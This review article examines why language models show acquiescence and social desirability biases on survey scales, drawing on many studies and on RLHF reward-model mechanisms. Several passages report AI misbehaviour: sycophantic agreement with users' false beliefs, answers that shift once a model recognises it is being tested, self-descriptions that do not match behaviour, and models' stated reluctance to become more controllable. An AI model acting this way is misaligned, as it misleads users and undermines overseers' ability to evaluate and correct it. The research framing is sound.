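Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness", but their experiment can't separate a habit of agreeing from a failure to notice mistakes. A judge that overlooks an error would also call the feedback valid. The prompt also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which may have given it some authority. Asking the same judges whether the feedback is wrong could separate the two causes, because a judge that tends to agree would answer yes more often, while one that overlooks errors would answer no. The pattern also doesn't hold for every task. Models scored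 clock drawings more harshly than people did, and GPT-4o-mini rejected almost every research paper in one automated reviewing system.

### Thirty-seven models as Lithuanian employees

Much newer models show less acquiescence. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-June 2026 against a survey in which 263 employees in Lithuania answered 68 items about their attitudes to change at work, job engagement and performance. The researchers gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, sex, education, job level and sector. The model answered all 68 items in Lithuanian as each employee, without seeing the employee's real answers.

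Two of the questionnaires contain both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used these two to measure acquiescence. They converted each answer to a scale from 0 (strongest disagreement) to 1 (strongest agreement), without flipping the reverse-keyed items. Their balanced agreement index is

index = (average of the forward-keyed items + average of the reverse-keyed items) / 2.

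Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items each count for half of the index, regardless of how many there are of each. If an employee who likes change averages 0.75 on the forward-keyed items and 0.50 on reverse-keyed ones such as "I don't like changes", the index is 0.625. An employee who dislikes change and averages 0.50 and 0.75, respectively, gets the same index, because the attitudes cancel out, leaving only net agreement. For a five-point questionnaire, Sühr and colleagues' agree bias is eight times the distance of this index from 0.5, so the two measure the same thing.

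Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report how far each model's average index lies from the human average, in units of the SD among the employees. The mean difference was +0.24 SD. The index was above the human average for 29 models and below it for eight, including all six Claude models. The table gives the range for the main model families.

| Developer and models | Number of models | Difference from people, in human SDs |
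|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1 | +1.26 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 | +0.21 to +0.89 |
| xAI Grok | 5 | +0.27 to +0.54 |
| Google Gemini | 5 | −0.03 to +0.91 |
| MiniMax | 2 | −0.28 and +0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | +0.11 and +0.14 |
| Anthropic Claude | 6 | −0.54 to −0.13 |

With 100 simulated employees and 263 real ones, a difference below about 0.2 SD could be sampling error, assuming that the simulated employees vary about as much as the real ones. By that rough standard, 21 models acquiesced more than people, five acquiesced less and eleven didn't clearly differ. Of MiniMax's two models, M2.7 and its successor M3, one acquiesced more than people and the other less, so acquiescence can vary even between models from the same company.

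Percentiles allow a loose comparison with 2023. If the employees' scores follow a bell curve, Nova 2 Lite's +1.26 puts it above about 90% of them, close to GPT-4's position among people in the earlier study. The average model, at +0.24, is above about 59%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored higher than more than 99% of people, and none of the 37 models comes near that. This suggests that acquiescence has declined but doesn't prove it, because the questionnaires, the languages and the people all differ, and only the 2026 models had personas.

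The answers also depended on whether the items were forward-keyed or reverse-keyed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 of the models answer repeatedly for 30 of the employees, and answers to the two kinds of item were negatively correlated in every model. The average correlation was −0.52, though GPT-5.4-mini's was only −0.08. Even that model did not simply agree, since it answered 2, on the disagreeing side, to "I don't like changes" in 552 of 560 attempts. The 30 real employees averaged 2.07, so the model got the average about right but removed almost all the variation between people.

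Models and people differed more, and more consistently, in how they used the scale. All 37 models chose the end points less often than people did, and the midpoint more often. The employees chose an end point 27% of the time and the midpoint 21% of the time. On average, the models' rates were 22 percentage points lower for end points and 17 points higher for the midpoint. Within a single questionnaire, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.79 points for models and 1.19 for people.

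The models' average answer over all 68 items was also 0.49 points lower than people's, although most models had a higher agreement index. This is possible because most of the items are forward-keyed. Suppose people average 4.2 on eight forward-keyed items and 2.0 on two reverse-keyed ones, while a model averages 3.8 and 2.8. If the two kinds are weighted equally, the model agrees more than people do (3.3 against 3.1), but its average over all ten items is lower (3.60 against 3.76). The model disagrees less with the negative statements, but it also agrees less with the positive ones, which are more numerous. On this survey, slightly more acquiescence went with less favourable answers overall.

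Some of the apparent acquiescence could also come from compression, if people disagree slightly on balance. Compression does not explain the differences between models as well, since Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost equally narrow spreads but lie at +1.26 and −0.36.

Telling models not to agree so much did not reduce their agreement. For six of the models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė added an instruction to use the whole scale, vary like a real person and avoid being overagreeable. The SD within a questionnaire rose from 0.82 to 0.99, but the agreement index also rose, from +0.21 to +0.33. Using more of the scale may have enlarged an existing lean. Because the instruction made several requests at once, the experiment doesn't show the effect of asking only for less agreement. Including three real employees' answers in the prompt left the index almost unchanged, at +0.18.

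All these figures describe personas, so Claude's low scores don't show how Claude would rate itself or someone's essay. The standard prompt also included an instruction to use the full range of the scale and not adjust answers for social desirability, because several models had stuck to the middle of the scale in trial runs. Each model received all the items together, so it could compare a statement with its opposite before answering. This probably makes acquiescence less likely than when each item comes in a separate prompt.

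### Yes, no and "Do you disagree?"

Survey researchers also detect acquiescence by changing the question instead of the statement. They ask one group to choose between two options and ask another group whether it agrees with the first option. If a larger share of the second group accepts the first option, the agree/disagree wording has increased agreement.

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues applied this method to nine models, now long out of date, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They rewrote 176 questions from American opinion surveys. One question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the new version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". They collected 50 answers from each model to each version of each question.

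Tjuatja and colleagues conclude from tests of five kinds of response bias that models generally do not show human-like biases, but their results for acquiescence alone are more favourable to the explanation. Six of the nine models moved significantly towards agreement, by between 1.9 and 18.5 percentage points on average. One moved significantly the other way, by 11.9 points, and two did not change significantly.

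The researchers also scrambled letters in the original questions, a change that hardly affects people's answers. Scrambling moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 12 to 29 points, much more than the 5.5 points for the invitation to agree, so the effect of the invitation is weak evidence that this model acquiesced. But scrambling had no significant effect on three of the six models, all versions of the largest Llama 2 model, and the invitation to agree raised their agreement by 7.3, 11.1 and 18.5 points. These results are the best evidence in the study that models of that generation acquiesced.

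In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) objected that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous and loaded, and ran a larger test with simpler wording. The test used questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Five models from 2024 or early 2025 received every question in five versions. One version offered two options, and the others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

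Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, which is the opposite of acquiescence. The German and Polish results show no clear pattern. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the first option, such as "valid", calculated from Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions. In the last column, accepting the first option means answering "no".

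| Model | Two options | "Is it?" | "Do you agree?" | "Don't you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" (answer "no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 43% |

The first four columns support part of the conclusion. Every model accepted the first option less often when accepting it meant saying "yes" than when it chose between two options, whereas acquiescence would have made the model accept it more often.

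The last column does not support the claim that the models prefer "no" regardless of its meaning. If they did, they would have accepted the first option more often when accepting it required a "no", but all five accepted it less often than in the two-option version. Braun reports an increase because the paper compares these "no" answers with the number of times each model had chosen the second option. For Llama 3.1 8B, it compares 1,390 "no" answers with 479 choices of "void" and similar options. But "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means "valid", and the model had chosen that side 2,915 times. The correct baseline is therefore 2,915, and the "no" answers were about half that number.

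The remaining pattern is a reluctance to accept the first option when the question states it as a claim. This is closer to disacquiescence than to a preference for the word "no". The two-option version always listed this option first, so a preference for whichever option comes first may have inflated the first column and exaggerated the drop.

The middle columns contain some evidence for acquiescence that Braun does not emphasise. In all five models, "Do you agree?" drew more "yes" answers than "Is it?", and "Don't you agree?" drew even more. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 37% to 42% and then to 47%. The effect of inviting agreement was smaller than the drop caused by moving from two options to a yes/no question.

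Newer results show that some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "must". For example, they told a model that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. In another version, they asked whether this is false. Only some of the inferences are valid, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

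Hasan and colleagues measure a model's lean towards "yes" by subtracting its accuracy on questions where the right answer is "no" from its accuracy on questions where the right answer is "yes". A model that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Scores ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to −0.66 for a small version of Gemma 4. Two models from the same company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored +0.10 and −0.25.

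The models with the most extreme leans could not do the task. Only nine of the 29 models did better than guessing on both kinds of question. Their scores lay between −0.32 and +0.10, and seven leaned towards "no". Models may fall back on a fixed answer when they can't work out the right one. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so models that reason before answering may lean less.

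A small change of wording had a much larger effect on some of the stronger models. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which literally mean the same thing. The second wording raised the share of "yes" answers in 22 of the 29 models. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 10% to 66%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 24% to 85%. These increases may reflect ordinary usage rather than acquiescence, because people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to seek confirmation, and "yes" then means "yes, it is correct". Hasan and colleagues count such an answer as an error because they score the literal meaning.

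### Why yes/no and graded answers can disagree

A model can lean towards agreement on a graded scale and towards "no" on a yes/no question without any change in its opinion. Suppose that on a five-point scale it gives 10% probability to 2 (disagree), 55% to 3 (neutral) and 35% to 4 (agree). Its average is 3.25, slightly towards agreement. A yes/no question has no neutral option, so the 55% must go to "yes" or "no". If the model says "no" whenever it isn't convinced, it answers "no" 65% of the time. If it gives the claim the benefit of the doubt, it answers "yes" 90% of the time.

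The subject of the statement also matters. A claim that a statement is hearsay, or that a conclusion follows from a premise, needs support, so "no" is a reasonable answer when the support is missing. "I am talkative" doesn't need that kind of support, and a mild 4 commits the respondent to very little. A model may also favour the word "yes" or "no" itself, a bias that has no counterpart on a scale of digits.

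None of these experiments gave the same models the same statements in both yes/no and Likert formats. The yes/no results are therefore weak evidence for or against acquiescence in Likert ratings. Comparisons of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are better evidence of how much acquiescence adds to those ratings.

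## The social desirability explanation: models endorse what sounds good

A model with a social desirability bias agrees with "I am generous" and disagrees with "I am stingy", while an acquiescent model agrees with both. If only desirability affects the four ratings in the earlier spending example, with d = 2 and the other terms at zero, "generous" and "thrifty" each get a 7, and "extravagant" and "stingy" each get a 3. The average is neutral, so a measure of acquiescence would not detect the bias. On a questionnaire made up of flattering statements, the same model would rate itself very favourably.

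This explanation also predicts low ratings, which acquiescence does not. Person X's statement about men, women and surgery sounds sexist, so the socially approved answer is to condemn it, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

### One question at a time or twenty together

The founding study is *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024). It gave eight models, all now long out of date, a 100-item questionnaire on the five broad personality traits, with answers from 1 to 5. The number of items per prompt varied from 1 to 20, and each prompt started a new session, so the model could not see earlier ones. People generally regard high scores as desirable on four of the traits and low scores as desirable on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low.

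GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction on all five traits as the batches grew.

| Trait | Shift in human SDs | Score with one item per prompt | Score with twenty items per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 1.42 | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Openness | 1.40 | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Agreeableness | 1.20 | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 1.11 | 2.87 | 2.02 |
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 3.00 | 3.74 |

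The average shift was 1.20 human SDs, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population. For the full set of models, Salecha and colleagues compared asking one item per prompt with asking ten. The shift ranged from 0.18 SD for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, with Llama 3 at 0.98. Larger and newer models tended to shift more: Claude 3 Haiku moved by 0.29 SD and the larger Claude 3 Opus by 0.62. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

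GPT-4's answers to single items averaged close to the neutral 3, but that may not be an honest baseline. A model might answer 3 because a statement about parties doesn't apply to it, then use more of the scale once it has more context. But stretching the answers away from the midpoint can't account for the whole shift. Extraversion averaged exactly 3.00 at first, so stretching would have left the average there, but it rose to 3.74.

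Salecha and colleagues also tested whether acquiescence could explain the shift. They used negations to make every item in the questionnaire reverse-keyed, and GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 SD to 0.54. With every item forward-keyed, it was 1.15. If larger batches had only made GPT-4 more likely to agree, reversing the items would have reversed the shift on each trait. Averaging the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed results cancels acquiescence, as in the spending example, and leaves a shift of about 0.85 SD attributable to desirability. This estimate is rough because models sometimes misread negations, which could also have reduced the shift on the reversed items.

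### Do models recognise the test?

Salecha and colleagues infer that models change their answers once they recognise a personality test. As evidence, they report that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified five random items as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its answers moved in the desirable direction even with a single item in the prompt. The shift was about as large as when it saw five items at once.

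The second result is stronger because the change to the prompt barely affects its length. It shows that information about the test can shift the answers, but not that GPT-4 used such information when nobody mentioned a test. A model that can name a survey when asked may not recognise it unprompted. Recognition also only loosely predicts the size of the shift. GPT-3.5 had the lowest recognition rate, but its shift of 0.48 SD was larger than PaLM 2's 0.36 SD.

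A larger batch also changes other things. The model writes all its ratings in one reply, and each rating depends on the ones before it, so favourable early ratings can make later ones more favourable.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) repeated the comparison with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models from 2024 answered as a random member of the public, with the items either in separate prompts or all together, 100 times each. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but its drinking score rose from 2.5 to 5.2. GPT-4o's drinking score hardly changed.

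O'Malley thinks the simplest explanation is that models recognise the test, but acknowledges that the experiment can't isolate this effect. A longer prompt might produce more clinical language, or a mixture of items might pull answers towards the midpoint.

It is also doubtful that these shifts are a bias. All 14 brought the model's score closer to the published average for the general population. People average about 3 on the depression questionnaire, while the models scored between 13.5 and 17.5 when the items were presented separately, which indicates moderate to severe depression. The comparison is approximate because the published averages come from particular countries and age groups. Still, a random member of the public probably has few symptoms, so the more desirable answers here were also more realistic.

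### Many models, one item at a time

If the shift depends on seeing many items together, desirability should have less effect when each item has its own prompt. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 chat models a 300-item personality questionnaire in this way and compared them with 20,993 people. For each trait, they split the answers into a response bias and a trait score. The response bias is half of Sühr and colleagues' agree bias, so it measures acquiescence, or disacquiescence when it is negative. The trait score uses the same unflipped averages, F for forward-keyed and R for reverse-keyed items:

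trait score = 3 + (F − R)/2.

Desirability affects the trait score, because a model biased towards calm-sounding answers agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things". The models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that social desirability does not explain the bias they found. This holds for differences between models, but a lean shared by every model would not show up in them. If all 56 models had scored one point too high on agreeableness, the split between trait and bias would be the same. The clustering near the midpoint is better evidence that desirability had little effect, and it matches GPT-4's near-neutral answers to single items.

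Other results do suggest that models share a lean towards desirable answers. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. We would expect such correlations if the models differed mainly in how good a character they presented, though a common response habit could also produce them. Comparisons of base models with versions trained to follow instructions suggested that the training moved scores towards desirable traits.

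### Honest and fake-good instructions

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) studied desirability more directly, by asking models to make a good impression. The researchers tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families in December 2025. Each model answered as 50 invented people whose levels on the five traits the researchers had chosen. For each person, the model rated 60 statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate) under two instructions: to answer as honestly as possible (honest) and to give a really good impression (fake-good).

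Okada and colleagues did not simply average the ratings, because some statements reveal more about a trait than others. They estimated a latent score θ, the level of the trait that best accounts for all of a persona's answers. In their model, the probability of a rating of k or higher is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λθ − κ(k)))).

Here λ is how strongly the statement reflects the trait, with a negative sign for reverse-keyed statements, and κ(k) is a threshold that rises with k. Each persona then has a shift, which is its fake-good θ minus its honest θ. The effect size for a trait is

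effect size = (average shift) / (SD of the shifts),

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a move in the desirable direction. If the shifts average 0.8 with an SD of 0.5, the effect size is 1.6. The denominator is the spread of the shifts, so even a small shift gives a large effect size if it is nearly the same for every persona. These effect sizes are therefore not comparable with Salecha and colleagues' figures, which use the spread of scores among people.

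All 45 effect sizes, one for each of five traits in nine models, were positive and statistically significant. Okada and colleagues describe them as similar in size to those from studies that ask people to fake their answers, though the human figures combine many questionnaires and scoring methods. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview about the earlier study, co-author Johannes Eichstaedt called GPT-4's shift an "insane effect size" never seen in humans. That may be true of shifts nobody asked for, but people also change their scores a great deal when researchers tell them to make a good impression.

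The experiment shows that these models, when asked to make a good impression, can tell which answers look good and can choose them throughout a questionnaire. Because the models were following an instruction, the results don't establish how much they favour such answers when told to answer honestly.

The second half of the study used a format meant to make faking harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each of 98 statements is in an adult. As a check, both models rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs, each matching two statements about different traits as closely as possible in desirability. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points. The table shows four of the pairs.

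| First statement | Desirability | Second statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Respect others" | 9.00 | "Remain calm under pressure" | 9.00 |
| "Am the life of the party" | 6.47 | "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" | 6.45 |
| "Keep in the background" | 4.70 | "Do not like poetry" | 4.63 |
| "Cut others to pieces" | 1.00 | "Dislike myself" | 1.02 |

For each pair, the model indicated on a seven-point scale which statement described the persona better and by how much. A respondent who only wants to look good has no reason to prefer either statement. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, although some models still shifted noticeably.

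However, scores from the matched pairs followed the personas' assigned traits less closely than scores from the ordinary ratings did, though most correlations stayed at 0.50 or higher. The drop may be partly due to having 30 answers instead of 60.

The desirability ratings may also help explain why GPT-5 rates itself favourably on four of the Big Five traits but not on extraversion. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. The model's average scores on the other four traits were between 0.8 and 1.6 human SDs more desirable than people's, but on extraversion it scored 3.10, slightly below people's 3.18. A general tendency to look good should have raised extraversion too. But several extraversion statements are not especially flattering, as the ratings for "Am the life of the party" and "Keep in the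 background" show, so choosing desirable answers would raise this score less. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 doesn't describe itself as outgoing because statements about parties and crowds don't fit an assistant well.

### Ratings of other people

Respondents can also make themselves look good through their judgements of others. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models with about 500 people on each of four tasks. The models were five base and six chat versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Each task used short descriptions of people or situations in which several attributes varied at once, such as nationality, religion and employment. The researchers then used statistical analysis to estimate how much each attribute changed the rating.

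One task asked how close a relationship the respondent could imagine having with the person described, on seven points from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". People in Germany gave lower ratings to Muslims, people who spoke no German and especially the unemployed. Some models reversed parts of this pattern. They rated Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model gave its highest ratings to unemployed people.

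Social scientists use such descriptions to disguise a study's purpose, so that people are less likely to give the approved answer. Weeber and colleagues found no such benefit with models. The chat models in particular favoured disadvantaged groups when the description named them, while negative stereotypes persisted in tasks that measured bias less openly. A settled attitude should have carried over to those tasks, so a learned response to explicit mentions of these groups fits the results better.

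### Would a model want to be more honest?

A survey in late 2025 asked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI for preferences instead of self-descriptions. For each of 173 traits, including "honest", "deceptive" and "slow", the models rated how much they would want a modification that gave them more of the trait, and how much they would want one that gave them less, from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly wants). Asking in both directions, for a total of 346 questions, guards against acquiescence.

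Each trait's alignment score is the survey author's own judgement of how far the trait would make an AI system safe and, in particular, controllable. The scores correlated with the models' stated preferences at 0.62 to 0.72 for Anthropic's models and 0.51 to 0.67 for Google's. For xAI's Grok 4.1, the correlation was 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

Aligned traits tend to have pleasant names, so a model could produce a high correlation just by preferring pleasant words. The survey controlled for this with people's ratings of each word's valence. The usual tool is a partial correlation, which estimates how two things are related once a third is held constant. Let r(wa) be the correlation between what a model wants and alignment, r(wv) the correlation between what it wants and valence, and r(av) the correlation between alignment and valence. Then

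partial correlation = (r(wa) − r(wv)·r(av)) / √((1 − r(wv)²)(1 − r(av)²)).

For GPT-4o, r(wa) was 0.605 and r(wv) was 0.673. If r(av) were 0.7, a made-up value, the partial correlation between w and a controlling for v would be 0.25, which is 58% lower than r(wa). In the survey, the control reduced the correlations for the non-Grok models by 31 to 77%, but all remained significant. The correlations for all six Grok models turned negative, four of them significantly.

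A negative partial correlation doesn't mean that Grok had harmful intentions. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.04 with alignment and 0.3 with valence. With the same r(av) of 0.7, the partial correlation is −0.25. Because this model tends to endorse pleasant words, and many of those are also aligned traits, its answers should show a clearly positive correlation with alignment. The correlation is instead close to zero because, between two equally pleasant words, the model tends to endorse the less aligned one more.

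The individual answers also suggest that models responded to how good or bad a word sounds. The roughly 25 traits that every model rejected include "stupid", "inarticulate" and "anxious" as well as "deceptive" and "power-seeking". Most models wanted to be more helpful, honest and ethical, with averages between 3.9 and 5.0. They were much less interested in becoming more "controllable", "obedient" and "submissive", which averaged between 1.2 and 3.8. The survey counts these as aligned traits, but they are not flattering. Grok 4.1 did not always reject bad-sounding words. It answered 1 in one run when asked about becoming "more scheming" and 5 in another, where it said that scheming would make conversations more fun.

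### Does valence control remove bias or preference?

People find the word "deceptive" unpleasant largely because deception harms people. A model could reject deception for the same reason, and its answers would then track the word's valence without being biased by it. Controlling for valence removes the effect of this shared reason along with that of any preference for pleasant words, so the share of the correlation due to bias could be much smaller than the 31 to 77% reduction.

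Controlling for valence can also leave some social desirability bias in place, because valence measures how pleasant a word is, while social desirability is how much people approve of the trait. "Punctual" is probably more approved of than it is pleasant. A model that picks whatever society approves of would still show a positive correlation with alignment after the control, which would look like a real preference. The partial correlations could therefore be either too low or too high as estimates of what the models prefer.

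Okada and colleagues' matched pairs remove desirability in a similar way, but their experiment has known right answers because the researchers chose each persona's traits. Matching nearly eliminated the effect of the fake-good instruction but also made the scores somewhat less faithful to the personas, so removing desirability may well remove some genuine information. The self-modification survey has no known right answers, so nobody can check how much genuine information its control removed.

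Models' behaviour provides an imperfect check on their self-descriptions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models described themselves with how people rated their replies to ordinary requests. The two correlated at −0.14 on guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. People and models acting as judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (0.63), so the behaviour was visible. Contreras suggests that training makes caution seem so desirable that models call themselves careful however they behave. But Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

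GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative and somewhat opposed becoming more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree with users), yet OpenAI had acknowledged that an update made the same model "overly supportive but disingenuous". This mismatch is evidence against treating the ratings as descriptions of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because a model could favour honesty and still fail to act on it.

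A better test of preference would describe the same conduct in flattering and unflattering words, as the spending example does with "thrifty" and "stingy". Researchers could ask a model in separate prompts whether it wants to be more candid and whether it wants to be more blunt, then do the same with "cautious" and "timid". Similar answers within each pair would suggest that the model's rating depends on the conduct, while a wide gap would suggest that the wording affects it. Since the words in a pair never mean exactly the same thing, the test would need many pairs, ideally with human ratings of how similar their meanings are.

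## The training explanation: models are trained to be helpful and to comply

When a model agrees too readily or picks flattering answers, the most commonly suspected cause is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train chat models to be helpful and pleasant to talk to, which could make them agree with statements, choose desirable answers, or both. This explanation concerns where the habits come from, so it can be true alongside the acquiescence and social desirability explanations. The main competing explanation is that models become positive earlier, from the text they learn to predict.

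### From raters' preferences to a number

Under the proposed explanation, people compare pairs of replies and tend to prefer the warm, affirming ones. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores each reply. Further training pushes the chat model towards high-scoring replies. On this account, the resulting tendency to affirm carries over from conversation to rating scales.

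Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the steps before the last one for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A standard reward model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. If raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score the agreeing reply about 0.5 higher. In the idealised version of the next step, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β·r) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. If all agreeing replies have one reward and all correcting replies another, then

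odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap).

Suppose a base model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time and the gap is 0.5. Agreement rises to 54% with β = 2 and to 76% with β = 4, so a mild preference among raters can make agreement much more frequent. If raters prefer the correction by the same margin, agreement falls to 14% at β = 2. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, the original preference for agreement raises that to only 2.7% at β = 2.

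Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to agreement than to correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies produced more agreement as the number of replies grew, while on the others it produced less. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the correcting replies scored higher on most questions.

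Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because the raters share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, but they have not tested this.

Reward models score words partly by how well they answer the question, not only by how positive they are. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One small model gave "love" a score of about 4.3 and "massacres" −9.3, which is reasonable given the question. The models also distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but this pattern reversed when the researchers asked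 a negative question, which would not have happened if the models had a fixed preference for positive language.

The last step, from conversation to numbers, has the least evidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) comes closest, finding that reward models favour replies that state a high confidence score, whatever the quality of the reply. This does reward higher numbers, but those numbers describe the model's confidence in its own answer, and learning to sound sure need not raise its ratings of essays or brownies. A more direct test, easily done with Christian and colleagues' method, would give reward models a Likert item followed by each digit from 1 to 9 and compare the rewards.

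The effect on ratings would depend on what the model has learned. A model that has learned to agree with users, and treats each statement as the user's opinion, would show acquiescence bias. One that has learned to come across as kind and capable would show social desirability bias. One that has learned to give high numbers would do so even when they are unflattering, as on an anxiety questionnaire.

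### When a prompt allows only a number

The pressure to follow instructions is separate because it comes partly from the prompt. Okada and colleagues had two models rate the desirability of statements from 1 to 9. They used wording from studies of people but added a requirement to return only integers, and they flagged replies that broke this rule. Researchers need such rules because software has to read thousands of answers, but the rules also exclude replies such as "no opinion" or "it depends".

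This pressure explains why a model gives a number, but not why the number is high. A model with nothing to report could just as well choose the midpoint, and one model appears to have done so. Five models answered a 40-item questionnaire on thinking styles, rating each item from 1 to 5. Half the items are about careful, analytical thinking and half are about intuition. The percentiles below compare the models with 399 college students.

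| Model | Analytical thinking, average per item | Percentile | Intuition, average per item | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.25 | 91 | 3.60 | 60 |
| Grok 3 | 4.15 | 85 | 3.60 | 60 |
| GLM 4.7 | 3.80 | 65 | 3.00 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.30 | 36 | 3.10 | 27 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.00 | 19 | 3.00 | 20 |

OpenAI's o3 answered 3 to all 40 items. Its answers followed the format but in effect didn't describe the model. Its percentiles are low because the students tended to give favourable answers, averaging about 3.5 on both halves.

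All five models faced the same items and the same scale, so the pressure to give a number cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.5 described itself so much more favourably than o3. Differences in training are the obvious candidate. OpenAI may have trained o3 to avoid claims about itself, but the questionnaire can't confirm this or show whether Claude's high score for analytical thinking is flattery or a fair description.

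### Positive text as a rival source

Ordinary writing contains more positive words than negative ones. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds and colleagues, 2014, cited in Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench*, 2026) reported this for a range of languages. Online reviews are also mostly positive, with star ratings bunched at four and five out of five. A model trained to predict such text could learn that a high number usually follows a request for a rating. Torrico suspected a similar cause for ChatGPT's praise of brownies.

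The possible sources make different predictions about base and chat models.

| Source of high ratings | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | Ratings already high | Little further change |
| Training on human feedback | No consistent lean | Higher ratings, by an amount that depends on the developer |
| Instruction-following pressure | Often no usable answer | Nearly always a number, but no predicted direction |

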